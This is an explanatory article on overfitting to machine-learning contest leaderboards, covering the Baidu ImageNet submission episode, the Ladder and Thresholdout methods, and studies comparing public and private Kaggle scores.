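A team that tunes its system to the test scores can gain more from luck than one that only picks its best result, because the lucky gains add up. Suppose a team tries 40 changes, roughly the number of submissions in the March burst. Each change alters the outcome on 200 images and is as likely to spoil an image as to fix it, so on average it has no benefit. The net effect of one change has a standard deviation of about 14 images. If the team tries the changes separately and publishes the best one, it gains about 30 images. If it instead tries them one after another, keeping each change that raises the score and undoing the rest, it gains an average of 5.6 images per change tried, or about 226 in all. That gain is nearly as large as Baidu's lead, but none of it would carry over to new images.

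The example assumes that every change affects different images. In practice many changes would affect the same borderline images, and later ones would reverse some of the earlier gains, so a real team would gain less. Still, it shows why the organisers' second objection is more serious than their first. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quotes Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won the 2013 contest, making a similar point, that someone who knows the test set can adjust a model's settings to suit it.

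Some of a team's gain from tuning on the test set may carry over to new images. The test set has twice as many images as the validation set, so a team that uses both can judge more reliably which changes help. The gain would still be unfair to rivals who kept to the submission limit.

The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* looks for signs of tuning in a graph of the team's results over time. Many of the results are scattered, as one would expect from a team trying different ideas, but three tight clusters appear near the end, and one of them leads up to the record. The post concludes that the team deliberately tuned its system to the test set. The clusters do look like tuning, but the scores all come from the test set, so they cannot show which changes improved the system and which were lucky. Lawrence wanted the organisers' full record of the submissions to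 be analysed. Scoring the system on new images would have been a more direct check, and researchers later did this for other ImageNet models.

### Wu's defence

After his dismissal, Wu denied breaking any rules. The server's upload page said, "Please note that you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and Wu told AIwire that his team took "you" to mean one person. On that reading, the paper's five authors could make 10 submissions a week, or 260 in half a year, so 200 submissions were well within the limit. Wu conceded that the team had twice made more than 10 in a week.

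The organisers issued their statements before this defence, so they did not respond to it directly, but they had taken the opposite view from the start. In their first notice, published on 19 May without naming Baidu (ImageNet, 2015), they applied the limit to a "group" and objected to its use of multiple accounts. Their reasons for refusing the comparison also hold on either reading of the limit, since a team learns as much from 200 scores whether or not it believes it is entitled to them.

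Wu's reading of the rule does not fit the numbers well. Five people would have needed only five accounts, but the team had at least 30. It also made more than 40 submissions in five days, over four times the weekly limit he claimed. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* adds that a limit per person would reward teams for signing up more collaborators and be unfair to smaller groups. It also reports that Baidu's team submitted more often than all the other teams combined, so the others apparently did not read the rule as Wu did.

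Lawrence was more sympathetic. He was a little uncomfortable with the per-person reading but found Wu's explanation plausible, and he thought Baidu should publish any further evidence from its inquiry. *Dear fellow Baiduers* (2015), a letter bearing the name of Andrew Ng, then head of research at Baidu, and reposted on a web forum, lends Wu some support. If the letter is genuine, Ng accepted that the rule was somewhat ambiguous and that junior engineers had heard rumours of other organisations holding several accounts. He added that the team specialised in computer systems and did not understand why avoiding overfitting mattered, but he did not regard any of this as an excuse. In *Ex-Baidu Scientist Blazes AI Shortcut* (2017), Wu told EE Times, "I think I was set up", and declined to discuss it further.

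### What a submission limit can enforce

Counting submissions by account doesn't reveal how many accounts belong to one team. At two submissions a week each, 30 accounts allow 60 a week. Nobody challenged the burst in March for two months, and the organisers acted only after Baidu had publicised its record. A team that avoided conspicuous bursts could have gone unnoticed for longer, and it would have needed only five accounts to make 200 submissions over the same 24 weeks.

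The rule also limited the rate of submissions but not the total. A team submitting twice a week from one account would reach 200 in just under two years. The contest had used the same test set since 2012, so a team could have collected that much feedback without breaking the rule.

Even when everyone obeys it, a submission limit protects better against systematic use of the feedback than against picking the luckiest of many submissions. Cutting 200 submissions to 48 would roughly halve the inflation from Hardt's voting attack, but it would reduce the gain from picking the luckiest submission by less than a fifth.

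After the episode, the organisers promised to monitor the server more closely. The risk of exposure may deter companies more than the submission limit does, because a company that wants credit for a record has to claim it under its own name. An anonymous entrant has less to lose and can open another account.

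## Leaderboards that reveal less

Besides limiting how often entrants can submit, organisers can control how much each score reveals. In 2015, researchers including Moritz Hardt proposed two ways to do this, the Ladder for competitions and the reusable holdout for data analysis more broadly. The proofs for both methods hold no matter how cleverly an entrant uses the feedback, but they require much larger test sets than most contests have.

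### How the Ladder works

Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's last reported score by a set step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With scores expressed as errors and a step of η, it works as follows:

1. Start with a reported error of R₀ = ∞.
2. Compute the public error L_S(f_t) of submission t.
3. If L_S(f_t) < R_(t−1) − η, round L_S(f_t) to the nearest multiple of η and report the result as R_t.
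4. Otherwise, report R_t = R_(t−1).

Here is an example with a step of 0.01:

| Submission | Public error | Needed for a new score | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | any error | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.245 | below 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.236 | below 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.238 | below 0.23 | 0.24 |

The second submission did better than the first on the public labels, but only by half a step, so the entrant sees 0.25 again. The fourth did slightly worse than the third, which is also hidden from the entrant. Trying small changes one after another and keeping those that raise the score no longer works, because small changes don't move the displayed score.

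Zheng points out that the margin in the third line is redundant because rounding already creates one. His simplified Ladder shows each entrant's best score so far, rounded to a multiple of η, and the displayed score changes after an improvement of about η/2. Unlike ordinary rounding, which did not stop the voting attack by itself, this method tells entrants nothing about submissions that fall short of their best.

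### What the Ladder guarantees

Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard by its leaderboard error, the largest difference at any time between the reported error and the lowest true error among the submissions so far:

leaderboard error = max over t ≤ k of | min over i ≤ t of L_D(f_i) − R_t |.

A leaderboard can therefore be accurate in this sense while giving no information about most submissions.

An accurate score for every submission would be more useful, but no practical method can provide one if entrants submit often enough. Theorists treat each submission as a statistical query, a request for an average over the whole source of the data, such as a model's true error. Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that no efficient algorithm with n examples can accurately answer about n² queries if each may depend on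 earlier answers. The proof relies on a standard assumption that certain problems are hard to compute. An efficient method for nearly n² queries already existed, so the limit is almost exact.

For 4,000 labels, n² is 16 million, which is more submissions than any contest entrant will make. But the two tasks also differ at smaller scales. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) compares them at a fixed accuracy. Answering k adaptive queries requires a test set whose size grows like √k, while tracking the best of k submissions requires one whose size grows only like log k.

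### Counting the possible histories

The Ladder's proof counts the models that an entrant could end up submitting. With full scores, an entrant who follows a fixed rule could have about 10^2518 of them after 700 submissions on 4,000 labels. Under the Ladder, each new report is at least η below the last one. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about 1/η new reports, and every other report is a repeat. Anyone who knows when the new reports came and what they were can reconstruct the whole history. Blum and Hardt show that this leaves at most

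(4k/η)^(1/η + 2)

possible models. With a step of 0.1, that is about 10^53.

The entrant's rule determines this list before anyone looks at the hidden labels, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound cover every model on it. Using 10^53 in place of k in the earlier formula gives a margin of about 13 points. The step can add up to 10 more, so with 95% probability the reported error is always within about 23 points of the best true error, compared with 85 points for full scores. A hundred times as many submissions would raise the Ladder's figure only from 23 to 25.

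A guarantee of 23 points is still too weak to be of much use, and a finer step makes it worse. A step of 0.01 allows 100 new reports instead of 10, and the same calculation gives 41 points. The best step balances the two sources of error. Both this step and the resulting leaderboard error are proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, the error in the example is 15 points.

The proof assumes that entrants learn about the hidden labels only through the reported scores, so it does not cover contamination, such as the stolen answers in the PetFinder.my contest.

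Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can have an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), or 4 points in the example. This limit applies even to models fixed in advance. Suppose that one of k models is slightly better than the others, which all have a true error of 1/2. A sufficiently accurate leaderboard would identify the better model, but n examples are too few to do that unless its advantage is at least of this order.

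The gap between the cube root and the square root matters a lot in practice. Zheng estimates that an error of 0.01 would take a million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. With those included, his inequality requires about 21 million labels for 700 submissions. If nobody adapted their models to the scores, about 51,000 would be enough. Zheng adds that organisers with so many labels might do better to release them as training data, and concludes that the Ladder's drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. But he knew of no attack as damaging as his bound allows, so the Ladder might work better than the proof suggests.

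### Entrants with several accounts

The simplest way to build a full leaderboard is to run a separate Ladder for each team, but a team with several accounts then gets several Ladders. Zheng shows that with M accounts the error bound grows by a factor of the cube root of M, so Baidu's 30 accounts would have roughly tripled it. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission sees a rounded score for each one, and the Ladder has almost no effect.

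Blum and Hardt suggest using a separate Ladder for each leaderboard rank, an alternative that does not depend on accounts. A new submission has to beat the score at a rank by the step size to take that place.

Zheng demonstrates that an attacker with two accounts can still exploit a leaderboard that hides scores and shows only exact ranks. The attacker submits a random set of labels from one account, then changes one label and submits the result from the other. The ranks show which version is better. The attacker then changes another label in the better version and submits it from the account that is behind. If that account moves ahead, the change was right. The attacker can reach a perfect score with about one submission per label.

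### A version that sets its own step

Organisers may not know in advance which step will suit a contest, so Blum and Hardt also propose a parameter-free Ladder. For each of the n public examples, it takes the difference in penalty between the new submission and the best one so far. The leaderboard score changes only if the new error is lower by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of these differences. This is roughly a statistical test at the 0.15 significance level.

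The step therefore shrinks when submissions resemble each other. With 4,000 labels, two coin-flip lists differ in correctness on half of them, and the step is 1.1 percentage points. If two models differ on only 1% of the labels, the step is 0.16 points. A team making small improvements to a good model would get more feedback than a fixed step of 0.01 allows.

Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic, because adaptation breaks its assumptions and it makes no correction for repeated use. Zheng found a way to exploit it. An attacker submits a list that is half "yes" and half "no", then changes one "yes" to "no" and one "no" to "yes" in each new submission. If both changes are right, the error falls by 2/n, while the test requires a drop of only about 1.4/n. The test therefore counts two lucky guesses as a significant improvement, and the new score reveals two labels at once. Changing a single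 label would not work, because the actual and required drops would both be exactly 1/n.

### A simulated attack and a replayed contest

Blum and Hardt also ran their simulated voting attack, with its 4,000 public labels, against the parameter-free Ladder. They adapted the attack by voting only among random lists that had improved the reported score. The reported error stayed close to the true 50%, and the remaining bias was no larger than one would expect from the luckiest random list.

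The attack fails because the attacker has too few lists to combine. Each new record is harder to beat, so even without a minimum step, only about seven of 700 random lists would set one. If the leaderboard showed full scores, the attacker would have about 350 lists for the vote.

A lucky advantage of a point or two can still matter if the attacker starts from good models. Allouah and Duchi ran a similar attack on HELM Capabilities, a benchmark for language models, by randomly mixing the answers of two models over 32,768 submissions. When the leaderboard reported every new record, however small, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 56% of trials. Reporting only improvements of more than half a percentage point cut this to 8.4%.

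Blum and Hardt also tested whether the Ladder would disrupt an ordinary contest. Kaggle gave them the submission files from its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams had made 1,830 submissions. They recalculated the rankings from the 1,785 files they could process, using 3,600 public and 8,400 private labels. Among the top ten submissions on the private leaderboard, the sixth and eighth changed places. On the public leaderboard, the fifth, sixth and seventh changed order.

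Even these changes were probably noise. Blum and Hardt used the private labels to compare the top public submission with each of the next nine. After they corrected for multiple comparisons, only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the top one.

The replay shows that the Ladder can rank a fixed set of submissions in almost the same order as Kaggle did. It cannot show how the contest would have gone if it had used the Ladder, because the teams saw every score as they made those submissions. With less feedback, they might have built different models or given up sooner. The contest also had little overfitting to prevent, and errors were slightly higher on the public labels than on the private ones.

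### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, deal with a broader problem. An analyst has full access to a training set but can use the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. A query can concern any average, such as a model's accuracy or the correlation between a variable and the label. For each query, Thresholdout does the following:

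1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An analyst whose results hold up on the holdout set therefore learns only that they hold up. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, meaning that changing any one holdout example barely affects the probability of any answer. Differential privacy was designed to protect personal data, but it also limits overfitting, because an analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual examples cannot fit a model to them.

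Dwork and colleagues simulated overfitting to a holdout set using data that contain no signal. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label. The simulated analyst chose variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The classifier took a vote among the chosen variables. With 500 variables, it scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

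This is nearly the same mechanism as the voting attack. By luck alone, about 5% of the variables, or some 500 out of 10,000, pass both checks. Their average correlation with the label in the holdout set is only about 0.015, but a vote among 500 of them has an expected accuracy of Φ(0.015 × √500), or 63%. Analysts commonly choose variables and then test the combined model in this way.

When the same analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04, the overfitting disappeared and the reported accuracy was within about four points of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables carried a weak real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

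Thresholdout guarantees an accurate answer to every query, including queries about poor models, until its budget for overfitted queries runs out. The total number of queries can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. The Ladder never stops answering, but it guarantees accuracy only for the best submission so far.

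Thresholdout is also awkward to use in a contest. It needs a second estimate to compare with the holdout average, whereas a Ladder needs only a list of predicted labels. If the second estimate is the training score, nearly every submission would use up some of the budget, because many modern models score almost perfectly on their training data and clearly worse on other data. Organisers could avoid this by using a separate validation set for the comparison, since the proof allows other estimates.

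The proof also requires very large holdout sets. With a budget of one, its constants require about 1.7 million examples to keep 700 answers within 10 points with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues used weaker settings in their simulations and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) combines the two ideas in the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise to the comparison with the previous best and to any new score it reports. Up to logarithmic factors, its error shrinks like n^(−0.4), where n is the number of labels, compared with n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder. If one ignores constants, the error after 700 submissions falls only slightly with 4,000 labels, from 15 points to 13. With a million labels, it falls from 2.7 points to 1.5.

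Hardt also explained why the original Ladder cannot do better. A voting attack on it soon stalls because random lists stop setting records, but an attacker who already knows some of the labels can keep the attack going. The attacker first submits wrong answers for those labels, then corrects a few more in each submission so that the overall score keeps improving. Each newly reported score also carries information about the random guesses on the other labels. Hardt proved that this kind of attack prevents any leaderboard from beating n^(−1/3) if its new reports stay very close to the measured scores, as they do in both of Blum and Hardt's versions.

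In Hardt's simulations, adding noise to the leaderboard scores mostly neutralised the voting attack when the noise was about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score. For 4,000 labels, that is about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, more than the difference between leading teams in many contests.

The n^(−0.4) rate may not be the best possible. Hardt conjectures that n^(−1/2) might be achievable, but proves that any improvement would also give a better method for answering general adaptive queries, a problem on which researchers had made little recent progress. The Ladder therefore avoids the difficulty of the general problem only when there are many submissions. With few submissions, tracking the best model is no easier than estimating every model's score.

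### Failure on small test sets

Biomedical contests often have only a few hundred patients, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the Ladder can fail badly on so little data. They simulated 120 examples, split about equally between the training, public and final sets, with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The score was the mean squared error, scaled so that always predicting the average outcome would score about 1.

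In the first attack, the attacker submitted a separate model for each variable and combined the variables with the best scores. The Ladder resisted this well. The 249th variable set the last record, and all later submissions received the same score, so the attacker could not tell which were any good.

The second attack used the leaderboard's records to choose variables. The attacker kept the variable that had set the last record, then submitted it with each of the remaining variables in turn and kept the addition that set the last record in that round. Ten rounds took nearly 10,000 submissions and produced a public error of about 0.4, although the expected error on the final set was still about 1.

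This doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's theorem. With about 40 public examples, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. It also applies only to scores with a fixed range, which squared error does not have.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' repair, LadderBoot, hides exactly when each record was set. It resamples the public examples at random with replacement b times, computes the score on each sample, and reports the average. It does this even when repeating an old score, so the reported number varies between submissions. With b = 10, the variation was large enough to hide the last record, but with b = 100 or 1,000 it was not.

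An attacker can still submit the same model many times and average the results. Organisers would therefore have to reject identical or very similar submissions, or keep some limit on the total number. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a contest that now allows three submissions might be able to allow 30 or 300.

### Adoption, and what entrants would lose

No major platform appears to have adopted the Ladder or Thresholdout. In 2016, Chaibub Neto and colleagues planned to use their own versions of these methods in future DREAM challenges, a series of biomedical contests. Blum and Hardt's code has been public since May 2015 and has 16 stars, according to Julia Packages' *A reliable leaderboard algorithm for machine learning competitions* (2015).

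Platforms have little reason to change, because they already award prizes by the private score. Entrants would also dislike the ties that coarser public scores would create. In a US National Institute of Justice contest on predicting which former prisoners would reoffend, the ranking often depended on the fourth decimal place, according to one entrant's blog post, *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*. The entrant's team adjusted its predictions to compete for a separate fairness prize. This worsened its error by only 0.001 to 0.002, but the team would otherwise have finished third or fourth among small teams in the first round. By Zheng's rough formula, a step of 0.0001 would need a trillion labels.

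Entrants would lose some precision that is only apparent. Most of the top ten in the Photo Quality contest did not differ significantly from the leader, so showing them as tied would arguably have been more accurate. But entrants would also lose real information. For example, if a team starts with an error of 0.250 and makes four genuine improvements of 0.003 each, a leaderboard with a minimum improvement of 0.01 shows no change until the fourth, at 0.238, and the team cannot tell which changes helped. Allouah and Duchi found that a larger minimum improvement reduced false winners, but that a very large one made the reported best score less accurate because it hid genuine progress.

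Nobody seems to have measured how competitors respond to a Ladder. In an early version of their study of 55 Kaggle contests, Lemus and Marshall estimated that changing disclosure affected results more than changing prizes or entry rules. That suggests caution about withholding feedback, although they compared contests with and without a leaderboard, and a Ladder falls between the two. But Hudja and colleagues show that, in theory, a public leaderboard can reduce effort and lower the winning result when a contest has a fixed end date. Blum and Hardt wondered whether a Ladder might lead to better submissions, since entrants would have to make a significant improvement before their score changed.

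### Competitors who ignore small changes

Blum and Hardt also offer the Ladder as an explanation for why reusing a test set often does little harm. If researchers use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect running a Ladder, and its guarantee applies even though the leaderboard shows every score. This argument assumes that a researcher cares only whether a model improved on the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle.

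This is plausible for researchers who publish only when they beat a record by a clear margin. Allouah and Duchi argue that it is less convincing when a benchmark reports several scores, because there are many ways to be best, and they propose a Frontier Ladder for that case. It is also doubtful for Kaggle entrants, who see every score almost unrounded. Entrants who keep a change because it gained 0.0002, or drop one because it lost that much, are using information that a Ladder would hide.

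## What public and private scores on Kaggle show

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests and found little overfitting by ordinary competitors. More recent reports suggest that the overfitting that does occur comes mostly from small adjustments tuned on small public test sets.

### All submissions, top submissions and random splits

Kaggle's Meta Kaggle dataset records the scores of past submissions. Roelofs and colleagues used it to study classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. Of these, 34 scored submissions by accuracy, 40 by AUC, 17 by mean average precision (a measure for ranked lists) and 29 by a form of log-loss. They examined the accuracy contests most closely, because a submission's accuracy and the size of the test set are enough to calculate how large a gap between public and private scores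 chance could produce. The same calculation for the other measures would require individual predictions, which Meta Kaggle does not include.

The broadest comparison plotted each submission's public accuracy against its private accuracy. The two rose together. If entrants had mostly been fitting the public labels, private scores would have stalled while public scores kept rising. In 33 of the 34 contests, a line fitted to the points lay close to the line where both scores are equal. One of these contests, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions.

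Overfitting among the leaders could be hard to see in a plot of all submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 10% that had the highest public accuracy. In two of the four contests with the most submissions, public and private scores still matched closely. In the other two they differed by about one percentage point. Public scores were higher than private scores in a contest on predicting purchases from the insurer Allstate, and lower in a speech-recognition contest.

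Chance could easily explain the speech-recognition gap. The public part had only 3,171 examples, so at an accuracy of 80% to 90% a random split would produce gaps with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The Allstate gap is harder to explain by chance. With almost 60,000 public examples and an accuracy of about 55%, the standard deviation is only 0.24 points. Choosing the top 10% by public score also favours lucky submissions, but with so many examples this adds a few tenths of a point to the gap at most.

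The Allstate gap was small compared with what an attacker could achieve, even if overfitting caused all of it. The contest received 24,532 submissions. On yes-or-no labels, a voting attack with the same numbers of submissions and public examples would inflate the score by about 14 points.

The most sensitive comparison used p-values. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues took the number of mistakes on the whole test set and calculated how often a random split would produce a gap between public and private scores at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, and if the submissions were independent, these p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This was roughly true of the voting-outcomes contest, but in most of the others too many were close to 0. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values and each team's first submission had the largest, as expected if feedback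 had caused some overfitting.

This pattern has other explanations. All the submissions in a contest share one split, and many come from the same standard software, so a single unlucky split can give hundreds of them the same gap. With a very large test set, even a trivial gap produces a small p-value. In the Allstate contest, even the first submissions had too many small p-values, although those teams had not yet received any feedback of their own. A reviewer of Roelofs and colleagues' paper thought the p-values were strong evidence that overfitting exists, while the other comparisons showed that it was mild. The evidence that it was mild is more convincing.

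### The outliers and a minimum test size

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each accuracy contest. In 29 contests the average was within about two points of zero, with positive and negative gaps roughly balanced. In the other five, public scores exceeded private ones by a larger margin. The researchers found a likely cause for each by reading the contest pages and forums and, in one case, asking the organiser. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the gap that a random split would produce at an accuracy of 80%.

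| Contest | Public examples | Private examples | Likely cause | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Split not random | 1.9 |
| Decoding the human brain | 1,745 | 2,313 | Split by person | 1.3 |
| KaKR machine-learning month | 209 | 209 | Small test set | 3.9 |
| Review sentiment (light) | 400 | 100 | Small test set | 4.5 |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Small test set | 5.0 |

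The figure for the brain contest is too low, because its 4,058 recordings came from only seven people and recordings of the same person resemble each other. In the three smallest contests, a gap of several points could be due to chance. Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove this effect, since they were all scored on the same split. The gap also narrowed among the very best submissions in these contests, where overfitting should be worst. Roelofs and colleagues therefore did not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting.

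Large gaps between public and private scores occurred almost exclusively in contests run for classes, which may have had less quality control than contests with prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, public and private combined, to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need more research. If 3,000 of those examples are public and a model's accuracy is 80%, a random split produces gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

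The total can be misleading, however, because entrants get feedback only from the public part. A contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had 10,000 test images, but only 300 were public. A test set of 10,000 examples also would not stop a deliberate voting attack, so the recommendation is best read as advice for contests whose entrants are trying to build good models.

### Large changes of rank at the end

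When Kaggle reveals the private scores, some teams gain or lose hundreds of places. Kaggle users call this a shake-up and often blame overfitting. But Roelofs and colleagues point out that a shake-up can also happen when many teams have nearly equal scores, because a small chance difference then moves a team past many others. They therefore studied scores instead of ranks. Overfitting can also leave the ranking unchanged, if it inflates every team's public score by the same amount.

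A 2026 contest shows how crowded a leaderboard can be. Entrants trained an add-on for one of Nvidia's Nemotron language models to solve nine kinds of puzzle. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) reports that 2,236 of the 4,355 teams scored at least 0.85 and only 66 scored above 0.87. The hidden test set had about 500 puzzles. All the scores Patel lists are multiples of 0.004, which suggests that the public and private parts had 250 puzzles each. One more correct answer would then have moved a team in the middle of the table up more than 400 places.

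Patel took part in this contest and nearly discarded a good entry. Patel's best submission by private score (0.860) had a public score of 0.844, the fourth highest of the seven submissions listed. The highest public score, 0.856, came from a reference solution that Patel had tested for comparison, and its private score was 0.832. Patel concludes that the reference solution had overfitted the public part and that a stronger model can have a lower public score.

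The numbers are too small to support the first conclusion. If each part had 250 puzzles, the reference solution solved 214 in public and 208 in private. That drop of six is less than one standard deviation of the difference a random split would produce. Patel's submission solved 211 in public and 215 in private. Over all 500 puzzles, it solved 426 and the reference solution solved 422, so the two models were almost equally good. Patel also identified the submission as the best only after seeing the private scores, which favours a model that was lucky on the private part. Choosing by public score would still have given Patel a worse final rank, but chance is enough to explain that.

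### What the 120 contests cannot show

Roelofs and colleagues did not include regression contests, where entrants predict a quantity such as sales or days in hospital. One wildly wrong prediction can dominate a submission's average error, and they would probably have needed the individual predictions to deal with such cases. Their study therefore provides no direct evidence about contests like the Heritage Health Prize.

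They also set aside contests where the public and private parts came from different people or periods, because distribution shift could explain the gap. One reviewer objected that such splits are often realistic. In the brain contest, for example, a useful model must work on people it has never seen, and a random split would have made it look better than it was. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is especially troublesome when data are close to a random split but not quite random. The study cannot test this because it cannot separate adaptive overfitting from distribution shift.

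Deliberate probing is also hard to detect by comparing public and private scores. The sample includes the cervical-cancer contest, where Whitehill reached a perfect public score without a model, but Roelofs and colleagues classify it as an outlier and attribute the gap to its two-stage test set. Attackers who used the uncovered labels only to train a real final entry might leave no gap. Their probing submissions would remain in the data, but a few dozen would barely affect an average over thousands.

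Another outlier, a contest on classifying cancer mutations, involved contamination. A team found the first-stage test data with its labels on a public website, and the organisers responded with a second stage. If contamination exposes the labels for both the public and private test sets, it may not produce a gap between public and private scores either.

Based on their results, Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test-set reuse make scores more reliable. This goes further than the evidence allows, because Kaggle contests commonly limit submissions, and little overfitting under a limit does not show that the limit was unnecessary. By Blum and Hardt's Ladder argument, competitors may also avoid overfitting by ignoring small changes in score. Still, the finding of little overfitting is consistent with research on new test images for ImageNet, where entrants had a decade to overfit.

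### Score gaps across 15 years of Kaggle

In 2025, Bönisch and Losaria looked at a broader range of contests. For each contest, they measured how far the average participant's public and private scores differed, as a percentage of the range between the best and worst public scores. The difference was usually about 5% to 10%. They take this as a reason to be cautious about public scores, but also as a sign that Kaggle entrants generally keep the difference small.

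The figure is hard to interpret as a measure of overfitting. It ignores the direction of each difference, so a team whose score improves on the private leaderboard adds as much as one whose score gets worse, and even a contest with no overfitting would have a value above zero. It also depends on the worst submission, because one very bad public score widens the range and makes every other team's difference look smaller.

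Their most extreme cases had other problems. A contest to predict a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans had only about 310 samples, and the scores were nearly indistinguishable from random guessing. In a stock-price contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public errors approached zero while private errors fell only gradually. The private scores came from real market data collected after entries closed. Near-perfect forecasts of stock prices are implausible, so entrants had probably fitted the public data in some way, but a change in the market may have widened the gap between public and private scores.

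### An ultrasound contest with 103 public images

Kooklan's November 2026 report, *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, gives much finer detail about a single entry in a Kaggle contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. Entrants predicted the muscle's thickness and the angle and length of its fibre bundles. The score combined the average errors, so lower was better. The public part had 103 images and the private part 206.

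Because the errors add up, Kooklan could isolate the effect of each decision by comparing submissions that differed in only one respect. In 45 of the 65 comparisons, the change moved the public and private scores in the same direction. Large public effects were a much better guide to the private effect than small ones.

| Size of the public effect | Changes tested | Same direction in private |
|---|---|---|
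| 0.01 or more | 29 | 23 |
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 15 | 10 |
| Below 0.003 | 21 | 12 |

The public score predicted the direction of the smallest effects about as well as a coin flip. Twenty of the 65 changes were late corrections, such as multiplying all lengths from one type of scanner by 1.03, and only nine of these moved the public and private scores in the same direction. In a small case of adaptive overfitting, the corrections that Kooklan kept improved the public score by 0.00921, or almost 4%, but worsened the private score, which was based on new images, by 0.00025.

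Those corrections explain only about a quarter of the final entry's gap. Its public error was 0.239 and its private error was 0.276, a gap of 0.037, but the gap was already 0.027 before Kooklan added the corrections. Earlier tuning may have caused some of the rest. The best version of Kooklan's own software used a length formula with two constants tuned on the leaderboard. It beat a simpler version by 0.067 in public and 0.038 in private, so more than half of the improvement carried over. The private images may also have been harder for these methods.

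Noise also led Kooklan to reject good changes. In two tests, newer models for detecting muscle fibres worsened the public score by 0.014 and 0.009, so Kooklan kept the old model. On the private part, the newer models' angle measurements would have improved the score by 0.012 and 0.005. A supposedly safer entry, which used a single length adjustment for all scanners, scored worse on the private part than the entry it was meant to hedge against, because Kooklan had tuned that adjustment on the same 103 images.

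The organiser let entrants choose settings for a whole type of scanner but prohibited them from using the leaderboard to tune individual test images. Kooklan's corrections followed that rule, which prevents label-by-label probing, but still failed to carry over. The entry finished 69th of 690 teams. One competitor's record can't establish how common this is, but it adds evidence from a regression contest, which the 120-contest study lacked.

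### When only the best score counts

Tencent's contest at KDD Cup 2026 asked teams to predict which clicks on its platform would lead to a purchase. The leaderboard kept each team's highest score, so a new submission could raise a team's displayed score but never lower it. Zhang and Ji, who finished 10th, concluded from this in *Dense Feature Representation over Sequence Modeling* (2026) that any change with a positive expected benefit was worth submitting.

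The rule can even reward changes that are harmful on average. Suppose a change has a one-in-four chance of raising the score by 0.002 and a three-in-four chance of lowering it by 0.002. The change lowers the score by 0.001 on average, but a team that tries it and keeps the better result gains an average of 0.0005. Each such gamble used up one of a team's three daily submissions, and Zhang and Ji did not submit three changes that had performed badly on their own validation data.

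For their final entry, they trained on all the available data and submitted versions saved after successive passes through it. The best scored 0.8285, 0.0006 more than a comparable model trained with some data held back. Repeating one training run had moved the score by about 0.0004. If five equally good versions varied independently with that standard deviation, the best would beat the average by about 0.0005. Choosing the best version could therefore account for much of the gain, though the saved versions were probably more alike than this calculation assumes, and the extra data may have helped.

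Zhang and Ji relied on the leaderboard partly because their own validation scores were misleading. Their model had an AUC of 0.842 in validation and 0.828 on the leaderboard. One technique to prevent memorisation lowered the validation score but raised the leaderboard score. They attribute this to distribution shift, because the validation data came from the same period as the training data and the leaderboard data did not. It was therefore reasonable for them to trust the leaderboard more than their own validation, even though the best-score rule encouraged them to gamble on it.

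### AI agents and validation scores

AI agents can overfit in the same way without a public leaderboard. MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past Kaggle contests, compares agents' solutions with those of human competitors. An agent typically sets aside some training data for validation, tries many programs and keeps the ones with the best validation scores. Those scores correspond to public scores on Kaggle, and scores on the benchmark's hidden test set correspond to private ones.

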